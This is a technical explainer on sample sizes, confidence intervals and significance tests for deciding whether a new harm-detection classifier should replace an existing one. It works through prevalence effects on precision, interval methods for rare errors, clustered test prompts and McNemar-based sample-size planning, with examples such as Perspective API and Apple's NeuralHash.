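# Sample sizes and confidence intervals for replacing one safety classifier with another

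## What changes when a harm detector is replaced

A harm detector, also called a safety classifier or guardrail model, is a model that scores content for harm. Online platforms and AI companies run harm detectors on posts, images, chatbot prompts and chatbot replies to find threats, child abuse imagery, requests for help with a weapon and other content their rules forbid. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective, a free detector of toxic language from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

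Operators often replace their detectors. Each time, someone has to decide whether the candidate (the new detector) should replace the incumbent (the one in use). The test sets are usually small compared with the traffic a detector handles. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison the testing firm ran in partnership with Nvidia, used three public test sets with a total of 7,232 prompts, a number that Perspective at its peak processed in a little over a second.

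### Scores, thresholds and reasons to switch

A detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score is above a threshold. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, returns a number between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, along with a yes-or-no flag. Developers who want a stricter or looser policy can set their own thresholds. Lowering a threshold catches more harm but also raises more false alarms.

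*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026), which describes a family of Polish-language detectors, shows how much a threshold can matter. The first version flagged too much talk of crime, so the developers recalibrated the threshold for that category, and they attribute the whole difference between the two versions to this change. On 3,000 randomly chosen user prompts, the published percentages for the smaller model work out to 110 flags before the change, 74 of them correct, and 85 flags after it, 66 of them correct. The change removed 17 false alarms but missed 8 more harmful prompts. On a separate set of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, the model's recall (the share of harmful items that a detector flags) fell from 70% to 56%. A comparison of two detectors is therefore always a comparison at two particular thresholds, and a candidate can look better on one kind of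 error because its developers chose to accept more of the other.

Developers replace some detectors to reduce the computation and delay added by checking every message. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a redesign that adds only about 1% to the computation required. A small probe of the chatbot's internal activations screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Other replacements broaden the content a detector can check. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes a detector OpenAI introduced in September 2024 that accepts images as well as text and covers additional kinds of harm.

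Developers sometimes replace a harm detector because they have a new model to guard. Anthropic judged its Claude Fable 5 capable enough in biology to help someone build a weapon, and launched it with a detector that blocked almost every biology question. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how staff then rewrote the rules that separate permitted from forbidden content, took comments from experts, made new training data and retrained the detector.

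Some operators have to replace their detector. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no direct help with migration. A detector can also be replaced without the operator knowing. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers or a changelog. When outside researchers rescored a standard collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. Hartmann and colleagues note that this cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. OpenAI warns users that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service, and that policies built on the scores may need recalibration.

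### A service with 100 harmful messages a day

A hypothetical service carries 1,000,000 messages a day, 100 of them harmful. Its prevalence, the share of all messages that are harmful, is 0.01%, which is a realistic figure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of a psychosis or mania emergency, and that 0.05% showed signs of suicidal thinking.

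The incumbent has a recall of 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags, is 0.5%. The candidate's developers put its recall at 93% and its false-positive rate at 0.3%.

| Per day | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 90 | 93 |
| Harmful messages missed | 10 | 7 |
| Harmless messages flagged | about 5,000 | about 3,000 |
| Precision | about 1.8% | about 3% |

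Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. For the incumbent, that is 90 out of roughly 5,090, or about 1.8%. A fairly accurate detector has precision this low when harm is this rare. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

If the candidate's figures are right, the swap catches about 1,100 more harmful messages a year and wrongly flags about 730,000 fewer harmless ones. But testers can only estimate a detector's true recall from a sample, and samples vary. Suppose the candidate flags 93 of 100 harmful test messages. The 95% confidence interval, which comes from a method that covers the true value in 95% of repeated samples, runs from about 86% to 97% (the exact ends depend on the method). An incumbent that flags 90 of 100 gets an interval from about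 83% to 94%. The two intervals overlap so much that the test barely distinguishes the detectors. With 1,000 harmful messages and the same success rate, the candidate's interval narrows to between 91% and 94%.

Confidence intervals narrow in the same way for *Baszta*, a rival Polish detector (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026). The interval for its F1, a single score that combines precision and recall, was about ±0.15 on the smallest test set, ±0.03 on one of 1,725 items and ±0.006 on one of 23,539. The width depends on how many examples a test set has of the thing being measured. The smallest set held 520 prompts, but only four belonged to the vulgarity category, and the average across categories included the uncertainty from those four.

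Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a stated size. Suppose the true recalls are 90% and 93%, and each detector is tested on a separate sample of 100 harmful messages. A conventional significance test then has a power of about 12%, so it would miss the improvement roughly seven times in eight. With 1,000 harmful messages for each detector, power rises to about 67%.

### Why precision does not carry over from the test set

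Precision depends on prevalence as well as on the detector. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the relation:

precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

The ratio of correct flags to false flags equals recall divided by the false-positive rate, multiplied by the ratio of harmful to harmless messages. Recall divided by the false-positive rate is 180 for the incumbent and 310 for the candidate. On a test set that is half harmful, the ratio of harmful to harmless messages is 1, so the incumbent raises 180 correct flags for each false one. On the live service that ratio is about 1/10,000, so the incumbent raises more than 55 false flags for each correct one.

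| Share of items that are harmful | Incumbent's precision | Candidate's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 95.2% | 97.2% |
| 1% | 64.5% | 75.8% |
| 0.1% | 15.3% | 23.7% |
| 0.01% (the live service) | 1.8% | 3.0% |

Both detectors look nearly perfect and nearly identical in the top row, but neither looks good in the bottom row, where the candidate's flags are 1.7 times as likely to be right as the current detector's. A manager who used the top row to plan a review team would expect almost no false alarms but get thousands a day.

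Test sets still usually contain a high share of harmful examples. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for AI agents under an attacker's control. Attacks made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied the share. In their own tests, one detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it had an 87.9% chance of ranking a random attack above a random harmless session. AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, but precision does. With attacks at 2% of sessions, the same detector's precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. In the guardrail comparison from Artificial Analysis, 200 of the 450 prompts in one set were unsafe. In another set, which came from real chatbot users, roughly 7% of prompts were toxic, which is still 700 times the prevalence in the running example.

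When attacks become rarer, a defence needs a roughly proportional drop in its false-positive rate to keep the same precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through 100,000 hypothetical interactions with a defence that stops 90% of attacks. If 1% of the interactions are attacks and the defence wrongly interrupts 1% of the honest ones, its precision is 47.6%. If 0.1% are attacks, the defence must wrongly interrupt only 0.1% of the honest ones to reach 47.4%.

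Recall and the false-positive rate depend on which items the test set contains, so testers can't measure them on any set they like and then plug the real prevalence into the formula. When Abbasi and colleagues held the attack rate at 2% and changed only the mix of harmless sessions, precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117. At a single setting, Górski and colleagues' detector flagged 5.5% of ordinary safe text, but 10% of the harmless items on one public benchmark and 86% on another.

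Differences like these can reverse the ranking of two detectors. On a benchmark that was 44% harmful, Górski and colleagues found that HerBERT-PL-Guard wrongly flagged 7% of harmless items, while Bielik Guard flagged 20%. Wróbel and colleagues had found the opposite on real user prompts, with rates of 4.7% for HerBERT-PL-Guard and 0.6% for Bielik Guard. Part of the gap arises because the study of real prompts judged each detector by that detector's own definition of harm. Still, an operator who had only the benchmark results would have picked HerBERT-PL-Guard, which raised more than seven times as many false alarms on real prompts.

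### Ten million labels

Drawing the test set at random from live traffic gives it the right mix of messages. This works well for measuring false positives. Among 10,000 random messages, the incumbent should raise about 50 false flags and the candidate about 30, and a small team can label that many messages.

A random sample of 10,000 messages is too small to estimate recall. It contains one harmful message on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. To collect 1,000 harmful messages, the operator would have to label about 10 million messages, which is everything the service carries in ten days. At 30 seconds a message, that would take about 83,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work for one person. Better sampling methods can greatly reduce the labelling, but they involve tradeoffs.

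Wróbel and colleagues lacked the resources to label all 3,000 of their real prompts, so they labelled only those that at least one detector had flagged. They could calculate precision from these labels but could not report recall, because any harmful prompt that every detector missed went unlabelled. OpenAI supplements its measurements of live traffic with sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, chosen because they are likely to provoke failures, and cautions that the error rates on them do not represent average traffic. Most operators similarly use one collection rich in harm to estimate recall and a random sample of traffic to estimate false positives.

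### Better, no worse, or good enough

"Is the new classifier better?" is often the wrong question to ask about a candidate, because it tends to combine three claims that need different evidence.

To show that the candidate is better, a test must rule out a difference of zero. To show that it is no worse, the operator first sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance it will accept, and the test must rule out any larger loss. To show that the candidate is good enough, the test must compare it with a fixed standard instead of the incumbent.

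Suppose a test puts the candidate's recall 3 points above the incumbent's, with a confidence interval from 1 point worse to 7 points better. The interval includes zero, so the test has not shown an improvement. But if the operator had set 2 points as the largest acceptable loss, the candidate would pass as no worse. If the service can accept at most five missed messages a day and therefore needs a recall of 95%, a candidate whose true recall is 93% fails even though it beats the incumbent.

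People often run a small test, find no significant difference and wrongly conclude that the two detectors perform alike. A test with 12% power will usually find no significant difference whether replacing the detector raises recall from 90% to 93%, lowers it from 93% to 90% or leaves it unchanged.

The claim that matters depends on why the operator is switching. If the replacement is meant to save money, it only has to be no worse than the current detector. If the rules have changed, comparing the candidate with a detector built for the old rules means little, so the candidate has to be good enough on its own. Perspective's users are in much the same position because they can't keep using it after December.

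The Fable 5 update combined two of the claims. Anthropic measured an improvement for ordinary users, whose biology questions sent them to a weaker model about 85% less often. For harmful content, it wrote that it had verified that the new detector would "still generally trigger". This is a claim that the new detector is no worse than the old one, but the announcement gives no margin or confidence interval for it.

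François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that buyers of detectors for child abuse imagery have an even harder time. Fewer than five commercial products can recognize previously unseen material, and their makers publish so little about error rates that customers set thresholds incorrectly. Most customers cannot check the error rates themselves, because the law in most places forbids them to possess the test material.

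### Where the two detectors disagree

Recall figures of 90% and 93% leave out something an operator would want to know: whether the candidate catches the same harmful messages as the incumbent plus a few more, or a rather different set. A two-by-two table of agreement supplies it. Testers run both detectors on the same items and count the four possible outcomes. Here is one way the day's 100 harmful messages could fall:

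| | Candidate flags | Candidate misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent flags | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| Incumbent misses | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

The 7 and the 4 are the discordant items, those on which the detectors disagree. Only these items provide evidence about which detector has the higher recall, because the 86 messages that both catch and the 3 that both miss count equally for each. With the two recalls fixed, the difference between the discordant cells is always 3, but their sum can range from 3 to 17. If the sum is 3, the candidate catches everything the incumbent did and three more messages. If the sum is 17, it catches ten that the incumbent missed but lets through seven that the incumbent would have stopped, which may all be of one kind.

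In real data too, detectors with matching totals can disagree on individual replies. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compares two widely used detectors, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, on 200 chatbot replies to harmful requests. Each classed 135 replies as refusals and 65 as compliance, yet they disagreed on 14, seven in each direction. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three detectors flagged broadly similar shares of answers (14%, 17% and 20%), but agreement between pairs was only moderate to substantial, with Cohen's kappa scores of 0.47, 0.48 and 0.66. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

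Raw agreement is a poor substitute for the table because rare harm inflates it. In *MUSE* (2026), an automated judge and WildGuard gave the same verdict on 98.3% of 1,175 items, but kappa was only 0.65. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 95% of the items by chance. In the running example, the incumbent and the candidate would agree on more than 99% of the day's traffic even if they never flagged the same message. Nearly all of that agreement would be on harmless messages that neither detector flagged. Testers therefore need a reference label for each item (the judgement of harmful or harmless that they treat as the truth) and separate tables for harmful and harmless items.

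## Theory: interval estimates when errors are rare

Recall and the false-positive rate are both proportions, and statisticians have several methods for computing a confidence interval for a proportion. With a few hundred items and a rate near 50%, the methods give nearly the same interval. But a good harm detector rarely makes errors, so its recall is near 100% and its false-positive rate is near 0%. At these extremes, the methods give different intervals, and the best-known one fails.

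### The textbook interval

Most introductory courses teach the Wald interval:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n)

Here p̂ is the observed proportion and n is the number of items. The square root is the standard error, which measures how much estimates vary from one sample to the next. The formula assumes these estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), 95% of which lies within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. If the incumbent catches 90 of 100 harmful messages, the standard error is 3 percentage points and the interval runs from 84.1% to 95.9%.

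The formula becomes unreliable as recall approaches 100%. If a detector catches 99 of 100 messages, the formula gives an upper limit of 101%. If it catches all 100, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%, which would imply that the detector never misses anything, even though it was tested on only 100 messages.

The Wald interval can also fail with large samples. An interval's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value, so a 95% interval should have 95% coverage. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the Wald interval's coverage for a true rate of 0.5%, the same as the incumbent's false-positive rate in the running example. Coverage is 94.5% with 591 items but drops to 79.2% with 592.

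One more item makes such a difference because errors come in whole numbers. A sample with exactly one false flag gives an interval that ends just above 0.5% when n is 591 and just below it when n is 592. About 15% of samples have exactly one false flag, and at 592 items their intervals all miss the true rate of 0.5%. Coverage then recovers as the sample grows, but falls again to 85.2% at 954 items. Many textbooks call the Wald interval safe if the tester can expect at least five flagged and five unflagged items. Brown and colleagues showed that even then coverage can fall to 87.5%, however large the sample.

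### Wilson and Clopper-Pearson

The Wald interval uses the standard error calculated from the observed rate. In 1927 E. B. Wilson proposed calculating the standard error for each possible true rate instead, and keeping the rates that differ from the observed rate by at most 1.96 of their own standard errors.

Take the 90 catches in 100 again. If the true recall were 83%, the standard error would be 3.8 points and the observed 90% would be 1.9 standard errors away, so 83% stays in. If the true recall were 95%, the standard error would be 2.2 points and the result would be 2.3 standard errors away, so 95% drops out. The Wald interval gets both of these wrong. Solving for the two limits gives the Wilson interval, in which z is 1.96:

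(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 90 hits out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 82.6% to 94.5%. Its centre is 88.5% rather than 90% because the formula pulls the estimate towards 50%, roughly as if the tester had seen two more hits and two more misses. The Agresti-Coull interval, a simplified version, adds those four imaginary items and then applies the Wald formula, which gives 82.3% to 94.6%.

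The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, does without the bell curve. It uses the exact probability of each possible number of hits in n independent trials. If a detector catches x of n items, the lower limit L and the upper limit U are the solutions to two equations:

P(x or more hits, if the true rate is L) = 0.025

P(x or fewer hits, if the true rate is U) = 0.025

Software computes L as the 2.5th percentile of a Beta(x, n − x + 1) distribution and U as the 97.5th percentile of a Beta(x + 1, n − x) distribution. For x = 90 and n = 100, the limits are 82.4% and 95.1%. Coverage is never below 95%, but the interval is usually wider than necessary.

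Working through every possible result of a test with 100 harmful items gives the exact coverage of each method:

| True recall | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93.2% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
| 95% | 87.7% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| 99% | 63.3% | 92.1% | 98.2% |

The Wald interval is least reliable for detectors with the highest recall. When true recall is 99%, about 37% of samples of 100 positives contain no misses, and each of those samples gives an interval of zero width.

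Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for samples of up to 40 and Agresti-Coull for larger ones. They call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" except for people who must have guaranteed coverage. That exception arguably includes an operator who has to promise a minimum recall. Wilson's coverage can drop to about 84% when the expected number of errors in the whole sample is only 0.18. When the interval misses the true error rate in such cases, it overestimates it, which is the safer mistake.

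Each of these intervals describes one detector, so comparing two requires an interval for the difference between them. The intervals also assume that the tester fixes the sample size in advance and looks at the result only once.

### When the detector misses nothing

For recall, an operator mostly wants to know how bad the miss rate could be. A one-sided 95% bound puts the whole 5% risk of error on that side. It is easy to derive when the detector has caught everything. If the true miss rate is p, the detector catches n independent items in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the miss rate at which that probability is 5%:

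(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is the rule of three. For 0 misses in 100, it gives an upper bound of 3% on the miss rate, and the exact bound is 2.95%. The test therefore supports a recall of at least 97%. A one-sided Wilson bound would be 2.6%, which is too optimistic because a detector with that miss rate would miss none of the 100 items about 7% of the time.

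Drug regulators require the same calculation when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked as well as how many patients they studied. That advice applies to detectors too, because a detector can have zero misses on a set of easy examples, however large the set is. The calculation does not apply to a red team's failed attacks, because they are not a random sample.

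Showing that a detector has high recall takes many harmful examples. To support a recall of at least 95%, the detector must catch 59 out of 59. For 99% it must catch 299 out of 299, and for 99.9% it must catch 2,995 out of 2,995. In the running example, 2,995 is the total number of harmful messages the service carries in a month.

A test that allows no misses also rejects many good detectors. One with a true recall of 99.5% beats the 99% standard, but it has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 items. Testers can instead plan a larger test that allows a few misses. One miss in 473 items supports a recall of 99%, and so do two misses in 628. They have to choose the size before they see the results, because if they add items after each miss until the numbers work, the risk of passing a detector that falls short of 99% is no longer limited to 5%.

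### A simulation with text classifiers

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, June 2026) tested seven interval methods under conditions common in text classification. Its simulation drew samples of 10 to 250 items from populations whose true rate was between 50% and 95%, and counted how often each method's interval contained that rate.

Three of the methods were bootstraps. A bootstrap draws items at random from the test sample, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new sample of the same size. It repeats this many times (2,000 in this study) and calculates the score on each new sample. The basic version, the percentile bootstrap, uses the range covered by the middle 95% of those scores as the interval.

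The Wald interval and the percentile bootstrap did worst. At a true rate of 95%, coverage was 66% for both with 20 items, and 40% for Wald and 38% for the bootstrap with ten. A detector with 95% recall catches all ten items about 60% of the time, and the bootstrap can't help then because resampling ten hits always produces ten hits. Wilson's coverage was 89% at its lowest, Agresti-Coull's never fell below 92.5%, and Clopper-Pearson's stayed at or above 95% almost everywhere.

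Recall depends only on the harmful items, and many test sets divide those among several categories, so the estimate for one category may be based on only 10 or 20 items.

F1 isn't a simple proportion, so the formulas above don't apply to it. Anglin simulated confidence intervals for F1 with 10% of items in the positive class and samples of 30 to 500 items. With 30 to 100 items, the percentile bootstrap rarely reached even 90% coverage. With 100 to 300, coverage was often still below 95%. Anglin proposes adding one imaginary item to each of the four possible outcomes (correct flag, false flag, miss and correct pass) before resampling, which brought coverage to about 95% in nearly every condition.

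### How large a sample the bell curve needs

Many AI developers use the bell curve for all their test results. Miller (2024), of Anthropic, argues for this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treating the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. Miller recommends reporting the standard error beside the score and going 1.96 standard errors either way for a 95% interval. The justification is the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws roughly follows a bell curve even if the draws don't. For scores of 0 or 1, the result is essentially the Wald interval. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the score is complicated.

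Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argued in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many tests are too small for bell-curve intervals to be reliable. They simulated 80,000 test sets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, with true accuracy anywhere from 0% to 100%. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. On a real 20-question test of tool use, some of the bell-curve intervals extended above 100% and others had zero width.

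Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian method first treats every true rate as equally likely. After x hits in n items, the probabilities of the possible rates follow a Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1) distribution, and the middle 95% of it is the interval. A similar method works for F1, where Bowyer and colleagues also found the bootstrap's coverage too low. The Bayesian interval depends on the starting assumption, which critics of Bayesian methods object to. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated models that were mostly good or mostly bad, so that the assumption was wrong, the interval's coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the bell-curve interval.

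The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Miller's argument requires many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the bell curve for tests with thousands of them. Their 92.5% figure may understate the problem for harm detectors because it averages over all levels of accuracy. For a detector with 99% recall, the figure is 63%.

The number of errors matters more than the number of items. Suppose the candidate wrongly flags 30 of 10,000 harmless messages. The Wald interval for its false-positive rate is 0.19% to 0.41% and the Wilson interval is 0.21% to 0.43%, so the choice hardly matters. If it wrongly flags 3 of 1,000, the observed rate is the same, but Wald gives −0.04% to 0.64% and Wilson gives 0.10% to 0.88%. Wilson is just as easy to compute, so there is little reason to use Wald in either case.

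### A thousand prompts from 50 templates

These formulas are valid only if the items are independent, and test prompts often aren't. For example, testers may write one request for weapons help and make 20 prompts from it by changing the weapon. A classifier tends to catch all 20 if it recognizes the wording and may miss them all if it doesn't. Translations, paraphrases and messages from the same user cause the same problem.

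Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of items in each cluster and r is the correlation within clusters. If r is 0, items from the same template are as informative as unrelated ones, but if r is 1, they all give the same result and only the first is informative. The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect.

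Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmful prompts, 20 from each of 50 templates, and the correlation r between results on prompts from the same template is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 149 independent ones. If the candidate catches 930, a 95% Wilson interval that treats all 1,000 prompts as independent runs from 91.2% to 94.4%. With the effective sample size of 149, it runs from 87.7% to 96.1%.

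| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 149 |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 165 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 769 |

Filling in the same 50 templates ten times as often adds almost nothing. Writing more templates helps a great deal.

Correlations this high occur in practice. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for clustering, using Anthropic models on three public tests. On MGSM, a set of school maths problems each given in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, which implies a design effect of about 3.5 and an r of about 0.28. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Harm detectors will have their own values, which testers must estimate from their own results. Anthropic's *A statistical approach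 to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, warns that researchers who ignore clustering may see a difference between two models where none exists.

Anglin simulated the same problem with texts nested within people. The classifier was right 90% of the time on average, but did better on some people's writing than on others'. Although the correlation within each person's texts was only about 0.1, an Agresti-Coull interval that ignored the nesting had about 65% coverage with 5 to 50 people and about 30 texts from each. With 20 people, using the effective sample size raised coverage to 93.0%, and also correcting for the small number of people raised it to 94.7%. A bootstrap that resampled people and then texts within each person, with imaginary items added, also reached 94.7%, while one that resampled only the people reached 91.7%.

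Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's clustered standard errors were also too small on small test sets. Their simulated clusters were much more strongly correlated than Anglin's, with an average r of about 0.6, so Anglin's corrections may not work as well at that level of correlation.

When a detector misses nothing, testers can't estimate r, the correlation between results from the same template, because all the results are the same. Suppose a detector catches all 300 prompts from 15 templates. The rule of three gives a lower bound on recall of 99% if the results are independent, but if r were 1, there would be only 15 independent results and the lower bound would be 82%.

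### Three false matches in 100 million photos

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to check photos being uploaded to iCloud, its storage service, for known images of child abuse. Its NeuralHash software turns each photo into a short code that should stay the same if the photo is cropped or resized, and Apple's system compares this code with those of known abuse images. This differs from how harm detectors usually work, but a false match is much like a false flag, and Apple's test shows the limits of even an enormous random sample.

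Apple (2021) reported that it compared 100 million photos with no abuse content against codes from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and got 3 false matches, which people confirmed by looking at the images. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 3 in 100 million runs from about 1 in 160 million to 1 in 11 million. For planning, Apple assumed a worst case of 1 in a million, 11 times the upper limit. It would review an account only after about 30 matches, to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

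Apple's assumed error rate was cautious for photos like those in its test. But Open Privacy's *ftpsi parameters*, an early critique, pointed out that outsiders knew almost nothing about what those photos showed. Apple described only one group, a separate set of about 500,000 images of adult pornography, which produced no false matches. By the rule of three, the true rate for such images could still have been as high as 6 in a million, six times Apple's worst case. These are also the innocent pictures one might most expect the software to confuse with abuse images.

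Later work showed that the kind of photo does matter. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, reports 12 cases of different pictures sharing a code among 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces, and none among the same number of photos without people. Apple reproduced these results. The study looked for matches between any two photos in a set, about 20 billion pairs, so its count isn't comparable with Apple's rate. But the finding raises doubts about the 30-match threshold, which offers the most protection when false matches are independent. One person's photo library may hold thousands of pictures of the same few faces, which makes it a cluster in which false matches may not be independent.

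No random sample could have measured the risk from deliberately made matches. Soon after NeuralHash became public, researchers showed that it was easy to alter a harmless picture until its code matched that of a different image. Apple's interval estimates how often ordinary photos match by accident, whereas an attacker keeps changing a photo until it matches. Such altered images are practically absent from ordinary collections, so testing 100 billion photos instead of 100 million would have narrowed the interval without making it any more relevant to an attack. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, Apple defended against forged matches by keeping the database of codes secret, checking matches with a second kind of code and having people review the images.

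## Theory: how many labelled examples a comparison needs

An operator comparing two detectors should decide how many items to label before seeing any results. By convention, testers accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference between two identical detectors and a 20% risk of missing a real difference of the size they care about (80% power). The sample sizes below use these values unless stated otherwise.

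### Two separate samples

Suppose the operator scores the incumbent on one sample of n harmful messages and the candidate on another sample of the same size. If the two detectors had the same recall, the standard error of the measured difference would be √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n), where p̄ is the average of the two recalls. Under the test, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors.

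If the candidate's recall is really higher by δ, the measured differences centre on δ instead of zero. For 80% of them to clear the cut-off, δ must lie 0.84 standard errors above it, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. Writing p₁ and p₂ for the two recalls, this gives

δ = 1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n) + 0.84 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n)

and solving for n gives

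n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² ÷ δ²

Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* checks this formula by simulation. For accuracies of 85% and 87%, the formula gives 4,724 items per model, and 80.2% of 40,000 simulated tests of that size detected the difference.

For recalls of 90% and 93%, the formula gives 1,356 harmful items for each detector, or 2,712 in all. The service in the running example carries that many harmful messages in 27 days. Raising power to 90% would require 1,814 items for each detector. Smaller improvements require far more items because δ is squared. Detecting a rise from 90% to 91.5%, for example, requires about 5,860 for each detector.

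The same formula works for false positives. To distinguish rates of 0.5% and 0.3%, the operator needs about 15,600 harmless items for each detector. That is more than ten times the number of harmful items, but harmless messages are easy to find.

### Both detectors on the same items

Both detectors can score the same labelled messages, so the operator rarely has a good reason to use separate samples.

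The standard test for shared items is McNemar's, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the discordant items. If b is the number of harmful items that only the incumbent flags and c the number that only the candidate flags, the test statistic is

(c − b)² ÷ (c + b)

and a value above 3.84, which is 1.96 squared, is significant. In the earlier table of 100 harmful messages, the candidate alone caught 7 and the incumbent alone caught 4. The statistic is 3² ÷ 11, or 0.82, so a split like that could easily be luck. If the same pattern held over 1,000 messages, the split would be 70 to 40 and the statistic 8.2, which would happen by chance about four times in a thousand.

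The sample size follows from the same reasoning as before. Each item now contributes +1 if only the candidate catches it, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 otherwise. If the detectors disagree on a share d of the harmful items, the variance of these values is d when the recalls are equal and d − δ² when they differ by δ. The formula, which Stata's *power pairedproportions* credits to a 1987 paper by R. J. Connor, is

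n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²))² ÷ δ²

The two recalls, 90% and 93%, don't appear in it except through their difference. Here is what it gives for the running example at several levels of disagreement:

| Harmful items on which the detectors disagree | Only candidate catches | Only incumbent catches | Correlation between detectors | Harmful items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (the least possible) | 3% | 0% | 0.82 | 260 |
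| 7% | 5% | 2% | 0.56 | 609 |
| 11% | 7% | 4% | 0.30 | 957 |
| 15.6% | 9.3% | 6.3% | 0 | 1,359 |
| 17% (the most possible) | 10% | 7% | −0.09 | 1,481 |

If the detectors' errors are uncorrelated, the shared set has to be about as large as each separate sample would have been. The operator still labels about half as many items, because both detectors are tested on the same set. If the detectors disagree on 7% of items, a shared set needs less than a quarter of the labels that separate samples would.

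The comparison depends on the items where the two detectors disagree. Among 609 items, they should disagree on about 43 (7%), splitting roughly 30 to 13 in the candidate's favour. If they disagree on 11% of items, the split is less lopsided, at 7 to 4, and the operator needs about 105 disagreements to be confident that the split isn't due to chance.

The top row may be unreliable because 260 items should yield only about eight disagreements, too few for the bell curve to be a good approximation. The exact McNemar test instead treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss. If all the disagreements favour the candidate, six are enough for significance (2 × 0.5⁶ is 3.1%) but five are not. A set of 260 items contains six or more disagreements 79% of the time, so in this case the approximate answer is about right.

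For false positives, the saving again depends on how often the detectors flag the same harmless messages. If they disagree on 0.4% of harmless messages, with the incumbent alone flagging 0.3% and the candidate alone flagging 0.1%, a shared set of about 7,850 is enough. If they never flag the same harmless message, the shared set must contain about 15,700.

These are all approximations. *Power and sample size evaluation for the McNemar test* compares several formulas, which differ mainly in the variance they assume when the detectors differ. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) simulated a test of two language classifiers on 500 items, with 10% disagreement and a true difference of 2 points, and found power of about 25%, compared with 29% from the formula above. Adding about 10% to the sample size the formula gives is a sensible margin.

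If the harmful prompts come from templates, the operator also has to multiply the sample size by the design effect, calculated here from the item-by-item differences between the detectors. Miller gives a standard error for this case. A design effect of 2 would raise the required sample from 609 items to about 1,220.

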